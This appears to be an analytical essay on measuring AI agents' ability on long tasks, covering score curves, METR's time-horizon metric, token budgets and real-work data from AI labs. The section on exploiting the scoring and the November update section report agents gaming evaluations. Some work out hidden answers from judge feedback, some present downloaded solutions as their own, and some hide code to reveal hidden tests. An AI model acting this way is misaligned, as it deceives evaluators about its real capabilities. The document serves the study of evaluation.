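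The forecast worked partly because 6.5 hours was well past the midpoint. Early in a run, when t is much smaller than t_mid, the curve is close to S_max × (t / t_mid)^β, so the data give a good estimate of the ratio of the ceiling to the midpoint but a poor estimate of either alone. For example, if one agent has a ceiling of 40 points and a midpoint of four hours, and another has a ceiling of 80 points and a midpoint of eight hours, both with β equal to 1, they have 4.4 and 4.7 points after half an hour. No realistic test could detect that difference, but after 12 hours they have 30 and 48 points.

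Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the curve. They treat a task as a network of small pieces of score, where the pieces an agent has already earned help it to earn others, as a working program makes later debugging possible. If x is the share of the attainable score earned so far, progress depends both on what is already there to build on and on what remains, which gives

dx / d(ln t) = β · x · (1 − x)

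Solving this equation gives the curve above. Time enters as a logarithm because the researchers assume that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. This explanation is plausible, but three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points against 0.390, and the researchers say they prefer theirs for its mechanism. For an evaluator, the choice of curve hardly matters inside the measured range. Far beyond it, the ceiling depends on the assumption that more time does not make new kinds of progress possible.

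### Single tasks

The regularity holds for averages over many tasks, and the error of the fit falls steadily as more tasks are included. On a single task, an agent may stay on a plateau for hours, jump suddenly, or submit something worse than it had before. The best-so-far score doesn't show these declines because it can never fall.

In one run, GPT-5.5 had to rebuild the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the raw detector data. It made 224 submissions, of which only 27 raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. By the fourth hour its score was 52.3. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, and the part that counted most towards the total, on the motion of the two black holes, had about 64 points out of 100. The agent concentrated on that part, and in the next hour raised it to 89 and the total to 59.7. The final score was 67.0. Stopping the run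 at four hours would have missed its largest gain and the clearest evidence that the agent could use feedback to decide what to work on.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Infrathon*, found late gains of this kind with newer models. Six models tried to speed up or shrink the software that trains and runs AI models, on 25 tasks with budgets of 12 or 24 hours. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half. The median of these gains was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best after going at least a quarter of the budget without one. On a task to compress a video generator's memory, Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then reached 8.58.

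An evaluator who sees no progress for three hours cannot conclude that the agent will make no more. A fixed rule such as "stop after two hours without improvement" would save money on most runs but cut off some of the most informative ones.

### One long run or several short ones

An agent's score can rise with time even if the agent does not adapt. Starting afresh every two hours would also raise its best score by giving it more chances to be lucky. Zhu and colleagues separated adaptation from this effect on 17 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. They compared an uninterrupted 12-hour run, in which the agent kept its files and feedback, with the best of six two-hour attempts, each from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1. The difference of 6.9 points is the value of what the agent had built and learned.

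The value of a longer run depends on the task. Hu and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks. The best short run reached 102.6% of the long run's performance when the task was to speed up a single operation, such as one kind of matrix multiplication. It reached 96.9% on components made of several operations and 77.3% on complete systems for training or serving a model. The result also depended on the agent, since Claude did better with short runs on three of the six tasks and Astra on none. Six tasks are a small sample, but it makes sense that short runs do best on single operations. These give an agent little to build on, so four independent attempts are worth about as much as one longer attempt.

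So an evaluator generally can't replace one 12-hour run with six two-hour runs, even though they cost the same. The replacement is safest on tasks that need the least adaptation.

Newer models also seem to learn faster. Zhu and colleagues picked 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around seven points out of 100, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on the previous best, though newer models did not consistently submit more often.

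Choosing tasks with similar first attempts removes some of the advantage of prior knowledge, but an agent may still remember a useful idea later in the run. This happened in METR's experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model. When agents started from a record set in 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed changes that it knew from later records. METR left those runs out of its results and started from a record more recent than most of the models' training data.

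### When agents change places

Suppose agent A has a ceiling of 50 points and a midpoint of half an hour, while agent B has a ceiling of 70 points and a midpoint of two hours, both with β equal to 1. After two hours, A has 40 points and B has 35. They have equal scores of about 43 points after three and a quarter hours, and after 12 hours A has 48 points and B has 60. An evaluator who stops at two hours would choose A, which is the worse agent for any job longer than three and a quarter hours.

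The two-hour test did show a warning sign, since A gained 6.7 points between the first and second hours while B gained 11.7. Recording only the final score would have missed this, so it is worth keeping the whole score curve even from a short test.

Hu and colleagues scored each of six models by its average rank across 25 tasks, with 100 meaning first place on all of them. After a quarter of the budget, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 84.0 to 79.2. Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0 at the halfway point and finished ahead by 91.2 to 75.2. One place in the ranking is worth 20 points, so Astra's early lead was about a quarter of a place on average. Each model ran only once per task, so chance may have affected the results. The overall order of the six models did not change after the halfway point, although on three tasks the leader at that point did not finish first.

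Together with the unchanged order in the ByteDance study, this suggests that a moderately early cut-off usually preserves the ranking of agents over many tasks. This evidence is less reassuring for someone choosing an agent for one particular job.

An agent may match a stronger one until it hits an obstacle. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that, in a simulated attack on a computer network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 to the 11th step and then stalled. If the budget had run out at step 11, the two would have looked equal.

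### Time allowed and time used

Giving an agent more time doesn't show more of its ability if it stops early. Agents often declare a task finished when they could still improve on it, so Hu and colleagues and METR both built harnesses that prompt them to continue. In three runs that Hu and colleagues examined, agents that had declared completion raised their scores by 7%, 14% and 25% when prompted. An evaluator who omits the prompt learns how the agent behaves on its own, but may mistake that for the limit of what it can do.

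Using more of a budget does not guarantee a better result. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a language model with up to 1,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and people rated the models. The correlation between the ratings and the GPU-hours used was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten agents. The agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000. These comparisons are between different agents, so they do not show how any one agent would have done with a smaller budget.

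### People and agents on the same budget

The most consequential reversal is in whether agents or people do better. RE-Bench (2024) gave agents and human experts the same open-ended problems in AI research engineering under different time budgets. METR (2026) summarises RE-Bench and PaperBench (2025) as showing that agents did better on small budgets and people did better on large ones. A test with only a short time limit would have missed the people's advantage on longer work.

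In July 2026 METR turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To find the horizon, researchers need separate curves of improvement against spending for the agent and for people.

For the training competition, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% reduction in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. GPU time made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. After re-running the agents' solutions many times, METR measured a speedup of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300 respectively, while those of GPT-5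 and Claude Opus 4.1 were zero.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The order of the two models is reversed in the first row, although that difference is tiny. The $14,400 is above METR's $10,000 limit per run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more after the money ran out. METR also notes that the horizon will look short if other agents have already made the easy improvements, as one had before the 78th record.

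METR explains the pattern with an apple-picking model. An agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, the low-hanging apples. It finds these quickly and then slows down, and a second pass doesn't double the total. People can find more kinds of improvement, and they do so at a steadier rate. METR adds that if agents stopped falling behind at large budgets, the curves would no longer cross and the horizon would be undefined.

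*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Models and people each had 40 GPU-hours for each of eight tasks. At least two experts attempted every task, 24 in all, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing time than the baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of what the experts cost. The tasks give quick feedback and their results are easy to verify, which favours agents. Also, 40 GPU-hours may be too few for the human advantage on long work to appear.

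Jaffe and Sherburn report two measures of progress that grow at different rates. The first is how much less computing time a model needs than the experts to reach a given score. The best models have doubled this advantage about every three months since December 2025. The second is the final score relative to the experts, which has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Both trends can hold because scores rise more slowly the longer an agent works. Agent A in the example above needs four and a half hours to reach 45 points and 12 hours to reach 48, so a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in time. An evaluator should therefore say which of the two a shortened test measured.

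### Token budgets

Many tests limit an agent's tokens instead of its hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its short hacking tasks, each testing a narrow skill, with increasing token budgets. About 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. The newest models scored even higher with 100 million or more. On software tasks, raising the budget from one million tokens to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

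According to The Decoder, AISI found across seven benchmarks that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, and that newer models gain more from larger budgets. A fixed token cap therefore lowers success rates most on long tasks, which shortens the estimated time horizon. It also understates the improvement between model generations.

AISI nevertheless caps agents at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons for hacking, to keep the results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* also quotes AISI as saying that without the cap, success rates would be "so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". Even with the cap, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours. The cap makes an easy test harder only by limiting how many tokens an agent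 can use. An agent that fails at 2.5 million tokens may well succeed at 25 million, and an attacker with money could pay for them.

AISI allowed 100 million tokens for tasks on simulated company networks, which require many dependent steps. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it would have gone further with more tokens. Such a result is a lower bound on the agent's ability.

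### Requirements that change

In real projects, an agent may have to adapt to changes in its goal as well as to feedback on a fixed one, and work that suited the old goal can become an obstacle. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight successive stages, for 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent received a new specification and had to extend its earlier program. It kept the files but not the earlier conversation, and it never saw the tests.

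In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching program code. The first stage requires exact matches and simple text patterns in Python files. The second adds two more programming languages, the third requires searches by code structure instead of text, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python has to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the fifth. The first stage alone would not distinguish this agent from one whose first version was easy to extend.

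None of the 15 models in the main comparison completed a single problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. These include the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. With only the current stage's tests counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages. Across models, programs passed the basic tests of the new requirement 64.6% of the time at the first stage and 35.5% at the last, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

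The code itself also got worse. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in a few overgrown functions, because agents tended to patch new requirements into existing code instead of reorganising it. In about as many runs, the code became more repetitive. When the researchers told the agents to write better code, the first version was cleaner, but the code then deteriorated just as quickly.

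It is unclear how much of the fall in pass rates is a failure to adapt. The later stages may simply be harder, and Orlanski and colleagues, unlike Jin and colleagues with their chains of bugs, did not run them from a correct earlier program. The agents also could not learn from test results, so the experiment does not show whether they would have reorganised the code after seeing what broke. It does show that a good first version is weak evidence that the agent can keep the program working through several changes of plan. The results predate the newest models.

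How much agents adapt thus depends on the information they receive. In the ByteDance study, where a judge scored each part of the work, agents improved for many hours and gained from their own experience. Most agents that received a new specification but no test results added to what they already had.

### More chances to exploit the scoring

In a long run with feedback, an agent learns about both its work and the scorer from each submission, and after hundreds of submissions it can learn to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. While building their benchmark, Zhu and colleagues asked an agent to predict the flow of a fluid around a cylinder. The judge returned the size of the error for each hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent used these errors to work out the hidden answers and submitted them as a table, for a perfect score of 1.000. The best attempt that modelled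 the physics scored 0.165.

Repetition can also inflate a score without any such intent. In a dungeon game, another agent removed its fixed random seed, which made its results vary more, and submitted 311 times. Its average result was 484, but a best-so-far score would have used its best result, 1,501.

The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks, made the feedback less detailed, limited submissions and scored random games over several hidden starting points. Each remedy has a drawback. Less detailed feedback, for example, also gives an honest agent less to adapt to. Hu and colleagues instead had a second model check every submission against the task's rules before scoring it. That model rejected a submission in which Claude Opus 5.5 had downloaded the human-designed solution's parameters and presented them as its own.

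A short test gives an agent fewer such opportunities, so it can understate both what the agent can achieve and how often it will cheat. In a long test, evaluators have to check that late gains are real. When a solution was reported as progress, METR re-ran it more than 40 times, and found that the gains GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded over their runs were noise.

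## Comparisons across test tasks of different lengths

Evaluators rarely have the same task at two lengths, or the money to let an agent work on it for 12 hours. More often they have unrelated tasks that take a person anywhere from a minute to a week, and they check whether agents that do well on the short tasks also tend to do well on the long ones. If so, a new agent's short results may roughly predict its long ones. This evidence is correlational, because a four-hour task differs from a four-minute one in subject, author and scoring as well as in length. Most of it comes from METR's suite.

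### How METR built its suite

Kwa and colleagues wanted to put every model since GPT-2 (2019) on one scale. No single test would work, because any test on which GPT-2 scored above zero would be trivial for the models of 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, they combined three tests of very different difficulty and ordered all the tasks by how long they take humans. The suite included the single-step items, the HCAST tasks, and seven research problems from RE-Bench, each large enough to occupy an expert for eight hours.

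*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the full HCAST collection as 189 tasks in 78 families, covering machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. A family is a group of variations on one job, such as an easy and a hard version of the same programming problem. Agents tend to pass or fail the variations together, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

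In 2025 METR reported that the best agents succeeded on nearly all tasks that took people under four minutes and on fewer than one in ten that took more than about four hours. It also reported that the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks on which an agent succeeds half the time, had doubled every six to seven months since 2019. Lee gives METR's estimates of this horizon as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

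Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the pattern held for messier tasks, which had more of the complications of real work. Agents did worse on these than the time humans needed for them would predict, but improved about as fast as on the tidier tasks. This is modestly reassuring, because even the messier tasks were self-contained and scored by a program, so they were only slightly less tidy than the others.

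The horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026 METR added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53. This brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite, and Lee's figure of three hours dates from after the change. METR attributed such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and random noise, and less to new software for running the tests.

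### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's curve rests on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, so the step from two minutes to four is as big as the step from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simpler of their two fits uses the formula

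ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance that an AI model solves a task with human time t. The number α is the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. The function f converts human time into difficulty, and all the models share it. METR's assumption is that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, provided that it never went down.

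The fitted f is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so on average a 30-minute task in this suite was barely harder for AI models than a two-minute one. To check that the bend was not just noise, the researchers split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from a curve fitted to the other four. The bent curve was more accurate than the straight one on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two curves are nearly the same for the strongest models.

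The correction therefore matters more for past progress than for current models. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon rose tenfold, from four minutes to 40. That is 3.3 doublings, 2.9 of them below 30 minutes, where the tasks were about equally hard. The rise from GPT-5's three hours to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 is two doublings, both on the steep part of the curve.

Replacing this suite's 30-minute tasks with its three-minute ones would change the average difficulty very little, because both lie in the flat stretch, but replacing five-hour tasks with 30-minute ones would change it a great deal. Tasks within the flat stretch still differ in difficulty, but the time humans take doesn't predict which ones are hard.

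The formula also shows that an evaluator learns little from tasks that a strong agent nearly always solves. The information that one attempt gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p, the agent's chance of success, is 50%. An attempt at a task that the agent solves 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as an attempt at one it solves half the time. An evaluator can therefore measure a weak agent's ability precisely with short tasks, but needs tasks that a strong agent often fails to measure that agent's ability equally well.

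Nguyen and Fithian converted each model's ability, α, into minutes with a simple rescaling. The results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons they had calculated. METR's number thus behaves like a general ability score in units of time. It is a reasonable way to rank models, but for models in the flat stretch it is less reliable as an estimate of the length of task they can do half the time.

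They also warn against extending the line beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate. Week-long tasks might be barely harder for agents than day-long ones, or much harder.

### Errors in the human times

All these comparisons depend on knowing how long the tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four engineers typically attempted each task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable measurement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a task counts as measured even if only one person succeeded.

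Estimates of task length can be strange. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor points out that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of a task they wrote and 10 hours for the hard version.

In a reanalysis published in late November 2026, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual models' horizons were much less stable. Including the uncertainty widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

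The trend holds because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same number, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR may have caused such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger engineers. Those engineers would have finished the hard tasks faster than the engineers who did the easy ones, making the long tasks look shorter than they are.

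Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's lead author, considered errors of this type in his January 2026 note for METR on the limits of time horizons. He argued that they would hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or a little over 13 doublings. If the longest tasks really took twice as long as METR thought, that would add only one more. But his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that the effect on recent progress could be much larger. For example, a horizon that appears to rise from one hour to four in a year doubles every six months. If the four-hour tasks should have counted as eight-hour ones, it doubles every four months. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so the apparent acceleration since 2025 is less certain than the trend since 2019.

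### Work where human time predicts little

The time humans take to complete METR's software tasks is a good guide to how hard those tasks are for AI, but this doesn't always hold across other kinds of work. Kwa's note puts models' time horizon for mathematics close to that for software, but their horizon for operating a computer by sight far lower, partly because they see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the physical world. Evaluators can account for these differences by measuring a separate horizon for each kind of work.

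Comparisons are harder still when task length is a poor predictor of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own follow-up, which found that human time was only weakly related to success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, even though the price a client paid should roughly track an engineer's hours. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. These jobs are software work, where METR found the strongest link between task length and success, so that link may depend on how METR chose and wrote its tasks.

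Khanal and colleagues compared scores on short and long tasks within software, web research and document processing. They sorted 396 tasks into four groups by how long they take a human, from under five minutes to over two hours, with equal numbers of each kind of task in each group. Ten open models attempted every task up to three times in each of two harnesses and earned partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. The average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average document-processing score fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

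Part of the explanation may be that an agent can write a script for work that a person does row by row. One of the medium-length document tasks, for example, requires merging several spreadsheets with different layouts and date formats. Khanal and colleagues recorded each task's expected number of tool calls separately from its human time, because a pilot study had shown that the two can diverge considerably between domains. An evaluator would apparently lose little by shortening the document tasks but a lot by shortening the software tasks. A shortened test therefore needs to be checked separately in each domain.

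The ranking of the ten models also changed with task length, and some models moved several places between the 5-to-30-minute tasks and those over two hours. This is direct evidence against choosing an agent for long tasks based on its results on short ones. However, the human completion times are mostly estimates, which the researchers checked by timing themselves on a sample of tasks, and results from open models may not apply to the leading closed ones.

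Khanal and colleagues measured how much each model's pass rate varied from task to task, and divided the variance on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours by the variance on tasks under five minutes. The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the mid-range ones. They present a high ratio as a sign of capability, but one would also expect a high ratio if the short tasks were too easy for the strong models. For example, a model that always solves 90% of the short tasks and never solves the rest has a variance of 0.09 on them. If it always solves half of the long tasks and never solves the rest, its variance on those is 0.25, which gives a ratio of 2.8.

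The strongest models also had the highest rate of what the researchers call meltdowns, up to 19% of runs. A meltdown is a sudden change from orderly work to a jumble of different tool calls, which they detected from the mix of tools used in the last five steps. They tuned the detector on runs that people had labelled, but it could still mistake legitimate exploration for a meltdown. They suggest that strong models melt down more because they try more ambitious plans. If so, a test too short to need an ambitious plan would miss the problem in the strongest models. On the long tasks, a harness with added memory lowered scores or left them unchanged for all ten models.

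### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's suite had too few tasks that the best models failed to measure their time horizons precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A METR researcher reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

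Cheating made the measurement even less certain. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and counted these attempts. The choice matters because a cheating run does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

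METR's 20 November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Growth continued on verifiable tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, compared with three- to fourfold on the trend METR found in 2025.

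These figures allow a rough check on how well the trend predicted longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes when Anthropic released it in February 2025. Doubling every six to seven months would have brought the horizon to between 8 and 11 hours by November 2026, whereas a working week is about 40 hours. The trend was useful for predicting direction, but its prediction was about four times too low after less than two years. METR also estimated, rather than measured, how long people would need for the new tasks, so the 40-hour figure is subject to all the uncertainty described above.

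An extrapolation from scores on many benchmarks did better. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines such scores into one number, without using data on how long tasks take people. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that about five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is close to METR's figure of a working week. Scores on other tests can therefore predict fairly well how a model will do on long tasks, at least when a program can check those tasks.

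METR's results were much weaker on tasks that need judgement. For example, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems at odds with the staff's view that none of the models' designs was useful, but ratings can improve before any design is good enough to use.

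METR was already using such tests before the update. For its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated and a cheaper version of the competition to speed up the training of a small language model. Having ratings already makes judgement cheap to test, because evaluators can compare a model's scores with people's without having experts read something new each time. But the dataset doesn't test whether a model can come up with arguments, which researchers also have to do.

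Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, links the gap to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method works best where a program can check each attempt, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. A suite of verifiable tasks therefore samples the work that AI companies find easiest to train on, and a one-week horizon on it does not show how well the model would do on other kinds of week-long tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Kinniment and colleagues raise the same concern in the title of the update, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

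### The dispute over realism

Critics doubted that METR's tasks resembled real work well before the November results. Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived, and METR had largely agreed in advance, since the list of differences from real work that he quotes comes from its own paper. He also argues that the horizon indicates almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, and that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Lee adds that workplace tasks depend on one another, goals change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

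By contrast, Marcus praises METR's tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph* as diverse, challenging and of high quality. He gives the example of a program for matching payments across time zones and currencies, with a 3,000-word specification. But he rejects using human time as the measure of difficulty. The SWE-Lancer and video results support his objection for tasks outside METR's suite. However, Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty well overall within the suite, so his objection is weakest for the tasks he discusses.

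Kwa concedes to critics that METR's tasks are isolated and well-defined. None involves repeated exchanges with a person, although most jobs that take months do, so he thinks a three-year horizon would be ambiguous. It could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one entirely alone. He also acknowledges a possible selection bias, since METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years.

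He claims only that horizons spanning several orders of magnitude are enough to estimate the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, which is narrower than what most people take from the chart. He does not know whether the "true" horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he sees little point in caring whether one model is 20% ahead of another. In January he still stood by the paper's forecast of a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, around 2030. If the horizon is now about 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass 167 hours in 2027.

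Kwa's defence works even if the test tasks are unrealistic, as long as the ratio between the lengths of the test tasks and the real jobs that agents can do stays the same over time. For example, if agents can always do real jobs a tenth as long as the test tasks they can do, every horizon is ten times too long, but the doubling time is still right.

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argues that the trend rests on six years of data and on similar exponential trends in other datasets, not just on the few tasks near the limit of the latest models. On the website of Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin argues that many of the other datasets also rely on annotators' guesses about human time, that their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them. If he is right, the agreement between datasets is weak evidence, because the same errors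 would produce the same trend in each.

Training is the most serious part of this objection because it could widen the gap. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. Their topics were public, so a company could inflate its result, even inadvertently, by training on similar problems. Kwa agrees that companies can train on any task that a program can grade. To avoid overestimation altogether, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use for training, which he describes as hard. Naam, who compares METR's figures with companies' records of their own work, thinks the gap is widening.

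Time horizons can also understate what agents can do. The METR researcher who described Opus 4.6's results notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but much better than a literal reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. These jobs had unusually complete specifications. For example, it is clear what counts as a correct translation by a compiler. A very long job with a clear goal and constant checks may be easier for an agent than a one-day job in which it has to find out what the client wants. An evaluator who has to simplify a task may therefore do better to shorten it than to make its goal clearer.

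## Evidence from real work

A test suite contains the tasks that someone thought to write and had the means to score. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on tasks that their own staff give to AI agents during a working day. Nobody shortened these tasks or tidied up their instructions. Agents finish them much less often than their test results suggest, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the agents and how much from the way the companies count.

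### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI explained its method. An AI classifier reviews researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI drops tasks whose outcome stays uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

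The November figures come from an updated method and count only tasks that the agent completed on its own. OpenAI estimates these success rates:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Placing each group at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's log-logistic curve through the two points for each month gives a rough time horizon. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. October's 50% figure is fairly secure because agents finished 46% of the shorter tasks that month, which is close to 50%. The 80% figures are less secure because they lie far outside the data. If agents had finished 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, that month's 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

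In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success, after raising the reported figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He gives about nine minutes for Google. Google released its chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and the chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend. The safety report on that model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components of the work are becoming automated.

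Success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the software that serves its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

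### Why the gap is so wide

Naam compares the companies' figures with the horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the predictions are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's, so they must be about nine hours and six hours. Both are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, is four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. At 50% success, METR's latest estimate of about a working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours above.

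Much of this may come from timing different people. METR times people who are new to a project, and in Kwa and colleagues' comparison they needed 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a 40-hour task would take someone who knows the code between 2.2 and 8 hours. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time "a human" would take. If its classifier estimates the time an experienced colleague would take, the difference between newcomers and insiders could explain most, and perhaps all, of the gap at 50%.

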